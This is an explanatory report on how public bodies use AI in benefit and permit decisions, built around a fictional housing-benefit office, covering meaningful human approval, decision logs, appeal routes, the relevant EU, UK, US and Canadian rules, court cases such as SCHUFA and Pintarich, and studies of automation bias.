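# Human approval, decision logs and appeal routes in AI-assisted public decisions

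## How AI takes part in decisions about citizens

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases, such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit, whether a builder gets a permit or a traveller a visa, how much tax someone owes, and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which a system's score, recommendation, selection or draft plays a part. An official often still makes the decision. If no human has a meaningful part in it, the decision is solely automated. Most of the concern is about adverse decisions, which refuse, cut, stop or reclaim something, or impose a duty or penalty.

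Four safeguards are meant to protect the people affected. A named official must approve the decision before it takes effect, a time-stamped record shows how it was made, a written document states who is responsible for what, and affected people learn how to appeal when they learn the outcome.

The example throughout is a fictional city office that pays housing benefit. It receives 40,000 applications a year. A model trained on past cases processes each one and recommends refusing 10,500 of them, a little over a quarter. Over 250 working days, that is 160 applications and 42 recommended refusals a day. The figures are invented, and they do not show how many of the recommended refusals would be wrong.

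### From filing to final outcome

Suppose a tenant cleans offices for an agency and her hours change from week to week. She applies online and attaches her payslips and tenancy agreement. Software checks that she has filled in every mandatory field, which does not yet decide anything about her entitlement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains which federal systems the directive covers, classifies this check as clerical.

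After that, a system can enter at several points, the earliest being the selection of cases for checks. A model ranks the day's applications by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud, and officials ask the people at the top of the list for more documents. Being selected is not a refusal, but a selected tenant waits longer, has more to prove, and can lose her claim because a document came late, while a neighbour with the same income whom the model ranked low may have her money within a week. The Canadian guide counts fraud estimates and triage by machine-defined criteria as part of decision-making, but not sorting applications by age or province of residence under rules set in legislation.

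Scoring assigns the person a number or a class, such as 0.81 for "income probably above the limit", and the official receives it with the file. The official can take 0.81 to mean that 81 in 100 such applicants are over the limit only if the office has compared past scores with applicants' actual incomes.

A recommendation turns the score into a proposed outcome. If the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, the official's screen shows "refuse". That threshold is a policy choice, although it often looks like a technical setting. If the office lowered it, the 10,500 would grow without any change in the applicants. A system can also influence the outcome without making a recommendation. If it condenses forty pages into a half-page summary and leaves out the payslip from a bad month, the official will probably refuse. The Government of Canada includes such summaries in its list of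 covered activities for that reason or one close to it, because they reach the official before the decision is made.

Systems that generate text can also draft the reasons in the decision notice, which tells the person the decision, the grounds for it and how to challenge it. The notice may give grounds the official never considered if the system writes it after she decides, but if the system drafts a refusal first, she starts from a finished argument for refusing. The Canadian guide excludes "drafting documents" from its scope only where this does not affect people's rights or interests, and drafting the reasons for a refusal hardly meets that condition.

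Last, the system can make the decision itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A New Zealand social security bill, which had its first reading on 29 May 2026, may go further. According to the country's Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, it would allow automated decision-making for every kind of benefit decision.

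After the notice, the tenant can ask the office to reconsider its own decision, which is called internal review, or go to an independent tribunal or court. Both count as an appeal in the broad sense. If she was right, the case closes only at correction, when the wrong decision stops having effect and the money reaches her account. The office may also reclaim benefit a year later if it thinks it overpaid her, and software can help with that too.

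An official who approves a decision near the end of this chain sees only the information passed on from earlier stages. Canada's rules therefore cover systems that make an intermediate determination, even when an officer makes the final decision.

### What each safeguard is meant to catch

Suppose the model takes the tenant's best month for her normal income and recommends refusal, while the payslips in her file show otherwise.

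The approval gate is the step at which an authorised official, the approver, must approve an AI-assisted decision before it can proceed. It is meant to catch mistakes in the recommendation before they cause harm, such as overdue rent. It works only if the approver's involvement is meaningful, which means that the approver has the time, documents and authority to depart from the recommendation.

The decision log is a time-stamped record of what the system produced, what the official saw and did, and what followed. It lets reviewers reconstruct the decision afterwards. A reviewer who has only a refusal and a signature cannot tell whether the tenant's payslips were on the approver's screen or which version of the model was running. The log also helps people who never complain, because once one tenant has shown that the model misreads irregular wages, the office can search for everyone else who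 was refused because of the same error.

Sometimes the facts are clear but nobody acts, because the approver relied on the model, the supplier points out that the office chose the threshold, and the benefits manager thinks the IT department should handle it. Assigning responsibility clearly remedies this. Offices often do so in a RACI table, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task.

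The appeal route in the decision notice catches errors that everyone in the office missed. It uses information that only the tenant has, for instance that a month of high income included a one-off holiday payment. But it depends on the tenant, so it does not help someone who does not understand the letter or who finds the appeal form after the deadline.

### What public law owes the person

These safeguards build on older duties in public law, the rules on how officials may use state power. Officials normally owe a person five things, though the details vary by country.

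A statute must give the office the power to refuse, and the official who uses that power must hold it personally or have it delegated to her by the office-holder named in the law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat similarly defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". A model holds no delegated authority, so an official must make the refusal unless legislation gives the model's output legal force.

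The office must also tell the person beforehand that a decision is coming and what the case against her is, and then tell her the result. For all but the lowest impact level, the Canadian directive also requires advance notice that an automated system will take part.

The reasons given to a citizen must let her see why the decision went against her. "Your income exceeds the limit" gives too little detail, whereas "We counted 2,150 for March as your usual monthly income" shows her exactly what to dispute.

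Giving someone a chance to be heard rarely requires an in-person hearing. In a benefit case, it is usually enough to send the claimant a letter asking for an explanation of an unusual month, and to have an official read the answer before deciding.

Review means that someone other than the original decision-maker can look at the case again and change the result. In many systems, it starts inside the office that made the decision and ends in a tribunal or court.

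A person can demand more of this when the stakes are higher. Lawyers call the general principle procedural fairness, and under the Canadian directive's definition, what it requires depends on how significant the decision is and how it affects rights and interests. For example, a decision that takes away someone's rent money requires much stronger safeguards than one that takes away a parking discount.

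### Which systems count

Rules on AI add to these duties only for the systems they cover, and governments, including those of the United States and Canada, differ in which systems they cover. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), Vought (2025) set the policy for US federal agencies as director of the White House budget office. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", but it does not exempt systems for being technically simple. A two-variable formula that a computer fitted to past data therefore counts as AI, while a program with a thousand hand-written rules does not.

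The Government of Canada asks whether a system "assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought", whatever technology it uses, so hand-written rules can be in scope. Automated calculations and straightforward criteria taken from a law or regulation are out of scope.

Suppose the office paid the tenant 4,800 over a year but should have paid 3,900 under a published formula. A simple debt calculator subtracts and reports a debt of 900. People wrote every step of the calculation, so M-25-21 does not apply. The Canadian directive probably does not apply either, because the calculator only does arithmetic on known figures.

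Now suppose the calculator has only a yearly income total from the tax authority, not weekly payslips. The tenant earned 400 a week for 26 weeks and nothing for the other 26, and she claimed benefit only in the weeks without work. The calculator spreads her total of 10,400 evenly over the year, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with welfare recipients' incomes, and so counts 200 of income in every week. If each unit of income reduces benefit by half a unit, the calculator finds an overpayment of 100 for each of the 26 benefit weeks, a total debt of 2,600, although she owes nothing.

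This version still follows only human-written rules, so it is not AI under the US memorandum. It very likely falls within the scope of the Canadian test, because it replaces a caseworker's judgement about when the tenant earned her money. The two definitions therefore differ less than they first appear to, since Canada's covers rule-based systems that replace judgement but not those that only do arithmetic.

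The two also differ on how much a system must contribute to a decision. Vought reserves the main protections, including human oversight and access to "timely human review", for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The memorandum presumes that systems handling benefit claims and access to public housing are high-impact, and they remain so even with human oversight. But an agency official can rebut the presumption in writing, the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. The Canadian rules have no "principal basis" test, and they cover a pilot from its first day if it contributes to decisions about real clients.

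Neither document would bind the housing-benefit office. M-25-21 applies to federal agencies, and Canada's directive covers about 97 federal institutions but excludes others, including the Canada Revenue Agency. The Canadian test is still the better model for a city's own policy, because a false debt of 2,600 harms the tenant just as much whether a person wrote the faulty rule or a machine learned it.

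### The main instruments and their dates

The oldest of the current European rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A law firm's note from after July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reported that Parliament and Council were still negotiating them.

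The United Kingdom has replaced its rules on solely automated decisions. Under new sections of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which govern law enforcement and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the person must be able to get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A benefit office would instead follow closely parallel articles that the same reform added to the UK GDPR.

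The EU's AI Act attaches duties to "high-risk" systems, including those used for the sensitive purposes listed in its Annex III, such as access to essential public benefits. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirmed in November that the amendment had been in force since 27 July and that the new dates are fixed.

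| Instrument | What it reaches | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Applies since May 2018; amendments proposed |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Systems for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits; products under Annex I | Start on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
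| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of decisions that rest on Annex III systems | General start date of 2 August 2026; practical effect before December 2027 unclear |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' AI, with the main protections for high-impact uses | Issued on 3 April 2025; agencies had 365 days to put minimum practices in place |
| Canada's directive | Federal systems that assist or replace judgement in administrative decisions | In force for systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020 |

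Article 86 is the part of the AI Act most directly relevant to someone like the tenant. It gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for organisations that use AI, points out that, unlike GDPR Article 22, it also applies when there is a human in the loop.

As worded, the amended *Article 113*, which sets the AI Act's timetable, does not postpone Article 86. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside those sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* likewise describes the Act as generally applicable from 2 August 2026, although it does not discuss Article 86.

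Two other provisions could delay the tenant's right to an explanation under Article 86. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules are among the postponed sections. The European Union also rewrote the transitional clause, Article 111(2), so that high-risk systems already in service before the new start date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the office's model went live in 2025 and does not change significantly, a lawyer could argue that the tenant has no claim under Article 86 until that deadline, though the point looks unsettled. This would be a poor reason to withhold an explanation, since ordinary public law requires the office to give her reasons for the refusal anyway.

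## When a human's approval makes the decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK successor protect people only against solely automated decisions. If a model recommends refusing a tenant and an official approves the refusal, the official's office can argue that a human made the decision, so these rules do not apply. Whether the office is right depends on what the official did before approving, which her signature does not show.

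Lawmakers tried to keep humans involved in decisions long before modern AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the ban beyond the courts, and the GDPR kept it. Taken literally, the word "solely" would exempt any decision in which a human had even a trivial role. The EU's data protection authorities therefore wrote in joint guidelines of 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

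### What the approver has to do

Human involvement is meaningful if someone considers the facts of the individual case before the decision takes effect, and has the power and knowledge to decide it differently. UK legislation now uses meaningful involvement to distinguish human decisions from automated ones, but does not list what it consists of. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists five criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM).

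The first criterion is that the approver reviews the decision while her review can still affect the outcome. If a refusal goes out overnight and she opens the file the next morning, then even a careful review doesn't change the fact that the decision was solely automated.

The reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The ICO lists ability and authority separately, and an office can provide one without the other. If the screen offers only a "confirm" button, she cannot refuse the recommendation. Even with a button to refuse it, she lacks the authority if a house rule lets only team leaders depart from the model.

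The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should know, for example, that the model handles irregular wages poorly, but she does not need to be able to rebuild it. Finally, she must take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests. In the tenant's case, she must consider the payslips themselves, not just the score of 0.81.

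The ICO wants officials to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to record how the human took part. People who designed the system do not count as taking part, because they finished their work before the tenant applied, and a clerk who only types in her data does not count either. The ICO also asks organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find profiles hard to explain or challenge. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or circumstances, such as using a score to predict a tenant's income.

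A decision can still be human when the reviewer agrees with the system. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats the warning as a human decision.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers similar ground in its July 2025 guidance but pays more attention to the conditions the reviewer works in. An official may have formal authority but be unable to use it if her screen hides the payslips or her manager expects a decision every two minutes. The regulator therefore asks organisations to examine the technology, the work process and their governance as well as the reviewer.

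The British guidance does not appear to be final yet. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and a law firm's article, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, reported that the final text would follow in the summer. On 13 November, though, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect before 2027. The details may change, but the core will probably stay, since the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, already based its test on whether a human reviews the decision before applying it and has discretion to alter it.

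### Involvement, intervention and supervision

Humans can also enter an automated process at other points, and offices sometimes count all of them as "a human in the loop". The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, separates human involvement from human intervention. Involvement is part of making the decision and helps determine whether it is solely automated. Intervention comes after a solely automated decision, when the affected person asks for a human to review it.

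The standard for the human is much the same in both. Someone who intervenes must have the authority to change the result, the original facts, and any new evidence the tenant sends. But a right to intervention does not turn the original refusal into a human decision, and it helps only people who use it.

A spot check does not make a decision human if nobody checked that case. Suppose the office audits 100 refusals a month and finds 12 wrong. It can correct those 12 and may learn what is wrong with the model, but it has not considered the refusals outside the sample. The ICO also points out that a spot check cannot replace human intervention, because the person affected does not start the check.

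Supervising the whole system is even further removed from the individual decision. A team may track error rates, adjust the threshold or switch the model off without opening the tenant's file.

| Human activity | When | Which cases | Does it make the decision human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Before the decision takes effect | Every case | Yes, if it is meaningful |
| Intervention | After a solely automated decision | Cases where the person asks | Not the original decision |
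| Spot check | Before or after | A sample | Only in checked cases, and only if the check comes first and meets the ICO's criteria |
| Supervision | While the system is in use | The system as a whole | No |

Regulators use different terms. The Dutch guidance uses "human intervention" for taking part before the decision, which the ICO calls "involvement". It is safer to interpret a policy by when the human acts than by which term it uses.

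### When the score is already the decision

The ICO's criteria depend on knowing which act is the decision. That was the point in dispute in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), on which the EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman identified in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the banks decided whom to lend to.

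The Court found that the score met the conditions of Article 22. There has to be a decision, and the Court read that word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which was true of the score, whatever a bank employee did later. It also has to have legal or similarly significant effects. On this point the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly before anyone at the bank opened her application. Rijo summarises the result as meaning that a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

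The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could be left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court thought this would leave a gap in her protection and make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

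For a benefits office in the EU, the ruling matters most directly when an outside body supplies the scores. An agency that calculates income scores for its own purposes and supplies them to the city may itself be taking Article 22 decisions. But if a contractor only runs the city's model on the city's instructions, the city remains responsible for the processing.

The fictional office runs its own model and holds both the score and the file, so the gap that troubled the Court is smaller, but the Court's reasoning still seems to apply. If approvers draw so strongly on the score that a high one practically always ends in refusal, the case has already been decided by the time they approve it.

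The Court gave no percentage at which approvers rely too strongly on a score. If approvers confirmed 10,290 of the 10,500 recommended refusals, or 98 per cent, they would seem to be following the score in "almost all cases", but conscientious approvers could produce the same figure if the model were accurate. The office would learn more from the files in which the payslips contradict the score. If approvers refuse those applicants too, it would be hard to maintain that they were weighing the evidence.

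If the score is found to be the decision, Article 22 as the Court reads it bans that decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A housing benefit is not normally a contract, and a tenant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. In practice the office would need legislation that authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable safeguards. UK courts may take the ruling into account, but it does not bind them, because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU.

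### A model that only selects claims

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British welfare benefits, is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review. In a November 2026 IBTimes UK news report, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a spokesperson says that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases.

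That assurance covers the decision to change or stop a payment, but selecting the claim for review is a separate step. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations which misidentify the decision can easily misjudge whether a human took part at the right point. The ICO uses "decision" for any conclusion, reached by analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. Choosing a claimant for review because a model evaluated her data probably qualifies. If staff only work through the model's list, nobody has been meaningfully involved in that choice.

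It is harder to say whether the choice is significant enough for the rules to apply. The ICO gives the example of a hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by urgency. It counts this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though doctors presumably go on to treat the patients. But a delay in emergency care is more serious than a request for a bank statement. For benefits, the answer probably depends on what happens after a claimant is selected. If payments continue during the review and she only has to confirm her address, the effect is slight. It is much greater if the department withholds money until she replies, or closes her claim when she misses a deadline. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot reliably tell which people their decisions will affect significantly.

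The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the trial, told IBTimes UK that staff find payment errors in only 21 per cent of reviews. That figure covers the department's reviews in general, not the new model specifically. If the figure is right, staff find no payment error in the other 79 per cent, so their final decisions do not follow selection as German banks followed SCHUFA's score. This suggests that staff make the payment decisions themselves.

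The same number makes the selection step look more troubling, because those 79 claimants went through a review for nothing. The group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Careful staff cannot correct such a pattern case by case, because they do not see the claims that the model passed over. Claimants would struggle to spot it too, since the department keeps some selection criteria confidential to guard against fraud.

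### Batches and drafted reasons

The approver in the housing-benefit office finds 42 recommended refusals on her list in the morning. She opens five, agrees with each, and then approves all 42 with one click.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, describes a very similar case in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every answer and has been trained to review every score, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that he rubber-stamped these rejections and that they were solely automated.

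By that reasoning, five of the approver's 42 refusals may be human decisions and the other 37 are not, although all the letters carry the same name. At that rate, 9,250 of the 10,500 refusals over a year would be solely automated.

Finding no errors in five files gives her only weak evidence about the rest. If one refusal in ten were wrong, a random sample of five would still contain no errors about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A larger sample would give her better evidence about the batch, but it still would not show whether this tenant's March wages were typical.

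The office also has 118 applications a day that the model does not recommend refusing. If no one reviews these, they too result in solely automated decisions with legal effect, because the ICO counts approving a benefit as having such an effect. A tenant whose award is too low because the model overestimated her wages can therefore need the safeguards as much as one who got nothing, but an approval gate for refusals alone would not cover her.

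Some batch approvals are harmless. If the council raises every award by the same fixed percentage, a person has already made the decision and the computer applies it. The ICO illustrates this distinction with a shop that decides which payment cards to accept and lets its system reject the others.

When a language model drafts the reasons for a refusal, the decision remains human if the approver had already read the payslips and decided to refuse, and she checks that the reasons in the draft are her own. If the draft comes first, she can still make the decision her own by checking the draft against the file. If she only corrects the wording, the system has made the decision.

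The finished letter will not show whether the approver examined the case. Specific reasons used to be fair evidence that someone had, since an official could hardly write about a tenant's March payslip without having seen it. A language model can now write the same paragraph in seconds, even if no official has seen the payslip. Evidence of the approver's involvement has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of which documents she opened before approving.

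The problem grows when each automated step relies on the output of the last. One system might extract 2,150 from the March payslip, a second treat it as the tenant's usual income, and a third draft the refusal. An approver who sees only the draft would find it consistent, because every sentence in it follows from the same mistake. The ICO addressed such chains in its October 2026 call for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to assess the whole workflow and does not accept that human input at one point is necessarily meaningful.

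### A letter that nobody decided to send

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Mr Pintarich owed a large sum in tax and interest. A tax officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, which included the interest. Mr Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

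The Full Federal Court had to decide whether the letter contained a decision to excuse him from paying the rest. Two of the three judges held that it did not. In their view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that an authority should not be able to disown an official letter on the basis of what its officer had or had not been thinking.

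The majority's reasoning could hurt the tenant in two ways. If the system sent her a grant that no official had considered, the office might later say that it had never granted anything. If the system sent her a refusal without an official considering her claim, the claim might count as undecided. She could then ask a court to make the office decide, but an ordinary appeal may require a decision. Legislation can prevent this, and Australia's social security law does so by treating the output of an authorised computer program as a decision of the responsible official.

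In *SCHUFA*, the European judges treated a calculation made without human thought as a decision. The Australian majority in *Pintarich* held that an official letter was not a decision because no human thought had gone into it. The courts were answering different questions, one about data protection and the other about a power to cancel interest, but the same unread letter could be a solely automated decision under one body of law and no decision under the other. Justice Kerr's view seems better than the majority's for people who deal with a benefits office, since they can only rely on the letter they receive.

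### Why a nominal approver is tempting

The four safeguards in the UK rules (information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result) do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An organisation can therefore save work by adding an approver, and it saves the most work if the approver does very little.

If a proper review took 15 minutes, reviewing 42 refusals a day would take ten and a half hours, more than one full-time official can manage. At one minute each, the reviews would take 42 minutes. If one-minute reviews counted as meaningful, the office would save almost ten hours of staff time a day and also avoid the four safeguards.

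The temptation to add a nominal human approval is greater where the law prohibits solely automated decisions. The EU prohibits them by default. The UK now mostly permits them with safeguards, but still restricts those that rest even partly on sensitive data such as health records. A housing-benefit claim may well include details of a disability, and an approver's name could then appear to make a forbidden process lawful.

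This can happen even when organisations are acting in good faith. Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment work believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that the tools were making them. Hiring managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. A benefits official with a long list of recommended refusals works under similar pressure, but the ICO's finding concerns private recruitment and comes without an error rate, so it does not show how often benefits offices do the same.

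Regulators judge whether a decision is human by what the reviewer did, regardless of job title. The ICO requires employers either to involve a human meaningfully in each decision about each candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions, so a nominal reviewer does not exempt them from the safeguards. Penalties can be large. The Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for fully automated decisions that suspended or removed drivers' accounts, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Because those decisions were fully automated, the case offers little guidance on how much an approver must read for the approval to count as a human decision.

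This answer is right in principle but hard for the tenant to use. She sees a name at the bottom of a letter but can't tell whether that person spent 15 minutes on her payslips or one. Even an approver who meets every criterion may give the model too much weight, as experiments on automation bias have found. If the approver misses the model's error as a result, the tenant still loses the special safeguards.

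Lawmakers can avoid most of this by making protection depend on the system's influence on the decision rather than on the absence of a human. The American and Canadian federal rules and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act already do that. A city office can offer the four UK safeguards to everyone who receives an AI-assisted decision without waiting for new legislation. It would then gain much less from having an approver who only signs.

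## How well people correct a machine's recommendation

An approver may read the tenant's payslips, have full authority to grant the claim, and still wrongly refuse it because the model recommended refusal. The approver may also overturn a correct recommendation. Whether an approval gate helps depends on how often approvers make each mistake, and many studies measure only one.

### Following a machine or following a stereotype

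Psychologists first studied automation bias in people who worked with cockpit and monitoring systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarizes their finding that people overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Training and explicit instructions to check the system reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

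*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If people deferred to machines as such, the algorithm group should have followed the prediction more often, but it did not in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904).

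The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, following advice when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk model to select cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal.

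Participants gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than a human expert's. This does not show that people resist bad advice, and if the approver accepts it from either source, the tenant loses her rent money.

Prior beliefs also mattered among Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations had no effect on that trust. An approver who behaved the same way would catch the model's mistake about the tenant if she already knew that cleaners' hours vary, but would probably approve the recommendation if she suspected people with irregular wages of hiding income.

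### Recruiters and bankers with a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that they knew might discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to use personal details to predict who would do well.

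In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had a "fair" model and 477 had a "generic" one. The generic models used gender and nationality, among other characteristics, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The fair models left out both. The researchers warned the group with generic models that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They showed the participants how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

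Participants followed the fair model no more than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This looks more like reluctance to use the models than automation bias.

The generic model still influenced them. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those with the generic model discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the preference for Germans. Participants departed from recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, including a clear preference for applicants from their own country.

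Most participants would have earned significantly more by never overriding the recommendations, whichever model made them, and those with a model earned no more than those without. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which belongs to the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

The experiment supports that conclusion for choices of this sort, but the participants had little to check the models against. They saw only the six characteristics of each stranger that the models used. They could not open a file or ask a question, whereas the approver in the housing-benefit office can look at the payslips. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants raised problems that she would recognise. They put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether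 they or the system had been right.

### When a language model gives the advice

A language model can give fluent reasons that persuade an approver, unlike a bare score such as 0.81. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised tests of how professionals handle such advice. In the study, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

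Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent. The training evidently did not protect them fully. The trial was small, though, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done with no advice. The model, GPT-4o, is also much less capable than current ones, which make fewer such errors. That helps the tenant, but an approver who has seen 200 sound drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

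An office can also let software decide which outputs a person reviews. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how arbitrary that selection can be. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in, for example, their instructions and examples. All eight agreed with human coders about equally often, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time. But for 24.3 per cent of the questions, at least two set-ups gave different labels.

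Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight set-ups, sending an output to a person if the model's score for it fell below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on the set-up. At those rates, the housing-benefit office would send as few as 360 or as many as 16,400 of its 40,000 applications to an official, and a technician might cause that difference by changing how the model words its answer. No reviewers took part, so the study does not show how many errors they would have corrected.

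There is evidence against replacing review with running the model several times and trusting the answer if it stays the same. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but a system that always treats a tenant's best month as her usual income would make the same mistake on every run and still pass the check.

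### Polish advisers who rarely objected

In 2014, Poland's public job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help someone could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated hardest to place, had little access to training or subsidised jobs. Advisers could change a profile they thought was wrong.

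Advisers in Poland's scheme for profiling unemployed people changed the computer's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to government data in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, which Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) wrote for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Accounts of the scheme give mostly practical reasons for the low rate. Advisers had little time for each person and feared that their superiors would question a change. Some also believed that a computer's result was objective.

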